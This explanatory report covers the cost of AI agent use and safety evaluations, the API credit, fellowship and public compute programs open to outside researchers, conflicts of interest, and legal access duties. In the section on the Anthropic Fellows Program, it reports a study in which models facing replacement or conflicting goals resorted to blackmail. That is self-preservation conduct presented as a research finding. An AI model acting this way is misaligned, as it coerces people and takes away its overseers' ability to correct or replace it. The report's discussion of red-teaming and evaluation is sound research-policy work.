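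A professor who spent an entire three-year, $600,000 grant on agents could cover one person's agent use at the OpenAI median for one year, with nothing left for salaries, students or chips. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year costs $300,000, half as much as the agents.

OpenAI's use has also been growing fast. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Mink's article in the newsletter The Rundown AI about an earlier OpenAI report, and it roughly quadrupled in about two months. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same monthly doubling. This rate can't last, because another year of it would bring the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day.

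But these figures overstate OpenAI's spending because, as Mink notes, the company doesn't pay list prices for its own inference. If its costs were like Anthropic's, at under 58 cents per dollar of sales, a year's use by the median researcher would cost it under $350,000. An outsider would pay the full $600,000 for the same work.

The figures also cover OpenAI's researchers generally, most of whose work may be unrelated to safety, and they measure what the agents consumed rather than what they achieved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Some of that gain may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Some researchers also complained of "AI slop" and poor judgment.

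Even so, people inside seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Some evidence also suggests that AI speeds up developers' research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but if METR is right, outsiders who can't afford as much AI will fall further behind, including in safety research.

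### What else keeps the work inside companies

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured a shift of AI PhDs to industry that had taken place by 2020, four years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the cost of test-time compute can't explain it. Higher salaries, better colleagues and the chips for training large models are more likely causes, and they would still draw people to companies if tokens were free.

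If every university had unlimited free use of the public APIs, outsiders could run far more tests of deception on released models and as many automated researchers as they could supervise. But free API use would do little for research that needs access to a closed model's internals, its training or its unreleased versions.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. According to Cotra, companies don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. Even invited evaluators can't always share what they learn. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To check METR's conclusion, an outside scientist would need that evidence more than a larger API budget.

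It can also be hard to say which research is done inside AI companies. Both studies of automated alignment research came at least partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and one of the three researchers on the later paper was at UC Berkeley. A count of safety papers could classify such work as internal or external. Both teams published their code and did most of their experiments on models that anyone can download, with budgets that a university group could raise. But the experiments that tested whether the methods worked on a frontier model, using Claude Sonnet 4 and the early version of Opus 4.8, required Anthropic's permission.

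## How credits, grants and public compute could widen access

Researchers who can't pay for inference can ask a developer for free API credits, or a government or nonprofit for grants and computer time. The awards meant for safety research tend to be small. A $1,000 credit covers a lot of testing when replies are short, but it wouldn't pay for a single run of the more expensive agent benchmarks.

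### Credits for safety researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for research on AI's risks and its effects on society. OpenAI lists alignment, interpretability, robustness and misuse among the topics it wants to support. The credits work with any public OpenAI model and expire after 12 months.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, $1,000 pays for about 25,000 replies of a thousand tokens each, before the cost of the prompts. That gives a tester a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 8,300 replies. Agent tasks are much more expensive. GPT-6 Astra averaged $3.26 per task on Artificial Analysis's index at max effort, so the same credit would pay for about 300 tasks, which gives the same chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100 tasks. The program can therefore support a serious study of a model's written replies, but only a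 rough study of its behavior as an agent.

OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months for credits, which is longer than the roughly three months before Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5. Researchers who already have credits can use them on a new model the day it goes on sale, so it makes sense to apply before the model is released. Anyone who runs out has to submit a new application and describe their progress. The credits don't raise a researcher's rate limits, and getting higher limits requires a separate request.

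Anthropic has offered something similar through its External Researcher Access Program, which it described in 2025 as a source of free API credits for safety and alignment research, limited to public models. *The 2026 Founder's Guide to Free AI/API Credits* still listed the program, with awards of $1,000. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company received thousands of applications each month and reviewed them on the first Monday. If 2,000 people a month each received $1,000, the credits would be worth $24 million a year at list prices.

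Google's Gemini Academic Program offers higher rate limits as well as credits, so it could help testers who reach a usage cap before they run out of money. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks first among its research areas of interest and includes safety as one of the things to measure. But Google doesn't state the amount of credits, and it can withdraw them at its discretion. The program was still open to applications in late June, according to a copy of Google's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

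Google also gives researchers credits for its cloud service, where they can rent chips and run open-weight models. Under Google's *Application guidelines*, faculty members and postdocs can receive up to $5,000 once, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year. At $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip, $5,000 would buy 2,000 hours, just enough to test two new designs on The Well, the physics benchmark that takes about 960 hours per design.

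### More money for scientists and startups

The same companies are far more generous to people who use their models for other purposes. Anthropic's AI for Science program gives up to $50,000 in credits per project. It mostly supported biology until the summer of 2026, when Anthropic extended it to other sciences (*Expanding support for scientists*). An older Anthropic help page gives a maximum of $20,000, to be used within six months, and lists computer science among the supported fields. An alignment project might therefore qualify, although Anthropic didn't design the program for testing Claude.

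With $50,000, a tester could run Claude Opus 5 through about 2,800 long office tasks at max effort, close to the 3,000 needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behavior. A $1,000 award would pay for about 56 tasks.

Both companies are also giving scientists access to their apps. Anthropic has opened 10,000 one-year subscriptions. A standard account is free, and one with five times the usage limits costs $15 a month. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four colleagues, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). An app account is useful for exploring how a model behaves, but evaluators usually need the API because it lets their software send thousands of controlled requests and count the tokens.

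Startups get the most credits. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* reports that the two companies each offer $500,000 in credits per startup in Y Combinator, a program that invests in young companies. With about 800 such startups a year, the offers could total $800 million. One percent of that would pay for 25 evaluations the size of the HAL leaderboard, with everything run eight times.

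The difference makes commercial sense, because a startup may become a large customer and an evaluator who publishes criticism probably won't. But it suggests that research awards are small more because of developers' priorities than because of what they can afford. Credits also usually cost a developer less than their list price.

Fellowships give more compute to the few researchers they accept. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays for about $15,000 of compute a month for four months, in addition to a stipend and mentoring. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot for outside researchers, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation and the oversight of agents.

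### Public computers and grants

The main public program in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of computers, data and models. It began as a pilot, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now setting up an operations center to run it. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reports an award of $35 million.

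Applying is fairly quick. A researcher submits a three-page request by the 15th of one month and gets a decision by the end of the next. A start-up allocation lasts about three months, and a full research allocation about a year. Graduate students can submit their own requests with a letter from their advisor.

Granted AI's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* also lists the condition that all project results must be open and publishable. This helps outside evaluation because nobody can run a test through the program and then keep an awkward result private. But it may rule out some tests of dangerous capabilities, such as those that use unpublished software vulnerabilities.

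NAIRR's chips are most useful for work on open-weight models. A university guide, UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, recommends the program for training jobs that need hundreds of H100 or A100 chips. Renting 100 H100s for a month would cost $180,000, though running a trillion-parameter model takes only about 25. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will use NAIRR resources to let researchers study the internal computations of large models. Such a shared service could keep one large model in memory for many groups, so each group wouldn't need its own 25 chips.

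Public clusters can't run closed models, but free GPU time can still cover part of the cost of evaluating them if the tasks themselves need GPUs. Hugging Face estimates that running MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, cost about $5,500, of which $2,700 was for GPU time. The rest was for API use by OpenAI's o1-preview, which processed 127.5 million input tokens and wrote 15 million output tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same number of tokens, its API bill would be about $1,620 even without caching, and the GPUs would be the larger cost. For PaperBench, GPUs account for only about $360 of the $9,500 total.

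NAIRR has also offered API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to the university guide. These credits may be more valuable to evaluators than the chips, because researchers apply for them through a public program and don't have to ask the company whose model they are testing.

Government grants can pay for people as well as computation. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 as a £15 million fund, with grants of up to £1 million and separate cloud credits. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gave safety researchers free access to a GPU cluster in 2023. Like NAIRR's chips, the cluster helps with research on open-weight models.

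ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score that it can reproduce, on systems that may cost up to $10,000 to run. The whole solution must be open source and start from a single notebook that finishes within 12 hours. Its scores on the public and semi-private puzzles must also roughly agree, to within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize chooses which submissions to verify and may refuse to pay. The fund rewards people who build strong systems, so someone who tries to reproduce a developer's score and fails would get nothing.

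| Program | Largest stated award | Who can apply | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | $1,000 | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | OpenAI's public models |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access | $1,000 | Safety and alignment researchers | Anthropic's public models |
| Gemini Academic Program | None stated | Academics in supported countries | Google's public models |
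| Google Cloud research credits | $5,000 | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students | Open-weight models on rented chips |
| Anthropic AI for Science | $50,000 per project | Researchers with a scientific project | Anthropic's public models |
| NAIRR | Depends on the request | US researchers, nonprofits, public agencies and some small businesses | Open-weight models, and closed ones through API credits |
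| ARC Prize verification fund | $2,500 | Builders of open-source systems with exceptional scores | Systems that use public APIs |

A freelance journalist would have trouble getting into most of these programs, because they require a link to a university or research organization.

Credits, grants and public compute don't give researchers access to the internals of closed models. Anthropic's AI for Science program, for example, doesn't cover fine-tuning or non-public models, which Anthropic reserves for a small number of testing partners.

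### What a given budget buys

The prices below come from evaluations described earlier. All of them are list prices, and each belongs to a particular model.

| Budget | What it would buy | What it wouldn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25,000 short replies from GPT-6.2 Astra, or 56 long office tasks with Claude Opus 5 at max effort | GPT-6 Astra's run on nine benchmarks at max effort ($3,013) |
| $10,000 | One PaperBench evaluation of o1, graded by o3-mini (about $9,500), or three GAIA runs at the highest recorded cost, with o3 ($8,487) | The cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 ($17,332) |
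| $100,000 | Five of those Astra runs ($86,660), or two HAL sweeps of nine models, including GPT-5 ($80,000) | One HAL sweep with eight repeats ($320,000) |
| $1 million | Three HAL sweeps with eight repeats ($960,000), or the full set of 12 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 twice ($717,006) | Those 12 Astra runs five times each (about $1.8 million) |

The PaperBench and GAIA prices are the weakest guide to current costs because they are for o1 and o3, which are old models. The Astra and Opus 5 prices date from the second half of 2026.

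The choice of harness can matter as much as the size of the award. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. A $1,000 credit would go as far in the cheapest configuration as $33,000 in the most expensive. But a tester who wants to know the most a model can do may not be able to use the cheapest configuration.

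Ten OpenAI awards would cover one PaperBench evaluation, but ten groups can't combine theirs in one account because OpenAI doesn't allow transfers. Each group could instead run two of the benchmark's 20 papers and share its logs in a common format, such as the EvalEval Coalition's. The groups would have to agree on one harness first, or their results wouldn't be comparable.

Benchmark designers can also plan for small budgets. In ResearchGym, an agent does original machine-learning research on five tasks, with $10 of API use and up to 24 hours on one GPU for each. According to Hugging Face, running every task three times costs between $540 and $1,260, which a small grant could cover. However, limits this tight can understate what an agent can do.

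### Tests that the rules don't allow

A researcher with enough credits to run a test may still break the developer's rules by running it. This is most likely in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI applies its ordinary usage policy to everyone in its program and tells researchers who lose their accounts to appeal. Anthropic doesn't exempt red-teamers in its AI for Science program, and it takes its usual measures against accounts whose prompts break the rules often enough.

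The problem predates the current programs. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* looked at company practices in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that well-meaning researchers had to either wait for approval from access programs that didn't respond or go ahead and risk losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing as long as the researchers follow established practices. Safe harbors would require almost no computation from developers, and could help red-teamers more than larger credits would.

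Safeguards can also block a legitimate test. Anthropic limits researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models because its Fable models refuse professional queries about biology and drug development. So a biosecurity group with $50,000 in credits couldn't measure Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It could only confirm that the safeguards work, or find a way around them and risk losing its account. Anthropic is setting up a separate program with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, but that program is for research and development in their field.

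### When the company under test pays

Free access to a company's models can bias research about that company even if no one suppresses a paper. Anthropic's published rules for its AI for Science program let the company choose projects at its "sole discretion" and cancel the program at any time. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may use their names and photographs in its advertising indefinitely.

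The rules don't give Anthropic a veto over what recipients publish, so any influence would be indirect. A researcher who hopes for a second award may pick a topic the company likes, or hold back an embarrassing result until the next application is approved. Readers of the papers also can't see which proposals the company rejected. If Anthropic funded ten studies of how helpful Claude is and rejected ten studies of how Claude deceives people, the published papers could all be accurate and together still give too favorable a picture of Claude.

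The Anthropic Fellows Program ties researchers to the company more closely than a credit scheme does. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and more than 35 percent of past fellows have gone on to work there full-time, so a fellow who wants a job has a reason to please the company. But the program has also produced unfavorable findings about frontier models. In one project, fellows placed 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. More than 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

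ARC Prize accepts money and credits from the companies whose models it tests, and its testing policy shows how an evaluator can protect itself.

| Safeguard | ARC Prize's rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted credits | Donors have no say in what it tests, how or when | A disappointed donor can stop giving |
| Disclosure | It names all donors and discloses donated credits | Readers may not learn how much of a given test the credits covered |
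| No veto | It doesn't withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request | A developer can refuse early access to its next model |
| A deadline | It publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release | The results may come after customers have adopted the model |
| Recusal | Board members and staff with an interest in a company stay out of decisions about it | The foundation as a whole still depends on donations |
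| Outside review | Three academics review its methods and policy | They don't check each result |

A written policy also needs someone to enforce it. ARC Prize's policy includes penalties for people who submit systems, up to permanent exclusion, but none for ARC Prize itself. All 12 of its GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than the policy's limit of $10,000 per run. There is no sign that OpenAI was involved, and readers could notice the exception because the limit was public. An evaluator with private rules could make the same exception for a favored company without anyone finding out.

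A pooled fund would go further by separating donors from the tests they pay for, because several developers would contribute and independent reviewers would choose the projects. The fund should hold cash, because credits from Google can't pay for a test of an OpenAI model. Cash would also let evaluators buy tokens like any other customer, without telling the developer what they were looking for. The Alignment Project is a partial example, since a government institute runs it and Anthropic is one of several backers.

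Even with pooling, developers would still share some interests, because none of them would gain from research showing that every frontier model had the same dangerous flaw. Money from outside the industry would help. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, investors and insurers to join AI companies in funding public assessments of how good the auditors are. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

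### What the law requires

Access that depends on a developer's goodwill can end at any time, so a legal duty would be more secure. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to creating one. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

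Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter. The Code also requires adequate compute budgets for evaluation teams, including enough for long runs and repeats. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to its most capable version, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. There are exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

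On paper, this would fix much of what credits leave unsolved. However, the Code doesn't set a number of tokens that counts as "adequate". A developer might consider $1,000 of free use adequate, but running one model through HAL's nine benchmarks eight times costs about $36,000 on average. The Code also doesn't oblige a developer to accept every evaluator who asks.

Illinois has taken a different approach in its law SB 315. Charnock and colleagues describe two of the law's duties for large frontier developers. A developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and it must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor will presumably need internal documents and perhaps access to models, but neither duty entitles other outsiders to free use or sets a compute budget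 for evaluations. Because the developer hires its own auditor, the auditor still depends financially on the company it audits.

The duty to publish a framework may not achieve much if developers commit to little in it. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, partly because vague wording left important decisions to the company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both promise external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A developer could meet a duty to describe its approach with a sentence like that. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer.

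### Reserving part of a developer's compute

A developer could also set aside a share of its own chips for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which it disbanded in May 2024. The pledge was for employees, so outside researchers had no claim to that computing power.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to move computation away from work that makes models more capable. Each company would log everything its chips do, sort the work by purpose, and publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the published shares. In one of their illustrations, the policy cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers.

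Outside researchers might benefit as customers under such a plan, because a developer with more chips to serve customers could lower its prices or raise its usage caps. The core proposal doesn't reserve any computation for them. Some safety research inside the company could also lose out, because Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Alignment methods that also make a model more useful would therefore count as capabilities research.

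The same accounting could show how much computation outsiders get, if developers had to report it as a separate category. For a developer with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, even 1 percent would be 10,000 chips, worth $219 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. That is about six times NAIRR's $35 million award.

Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error in such disclosures to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. An error of that size could hide the whole 1 percent. But outside researchers would know how much computation they received and could publish the amount, so this part of a disclosure would be easier to check than a company's account of its own safety research.
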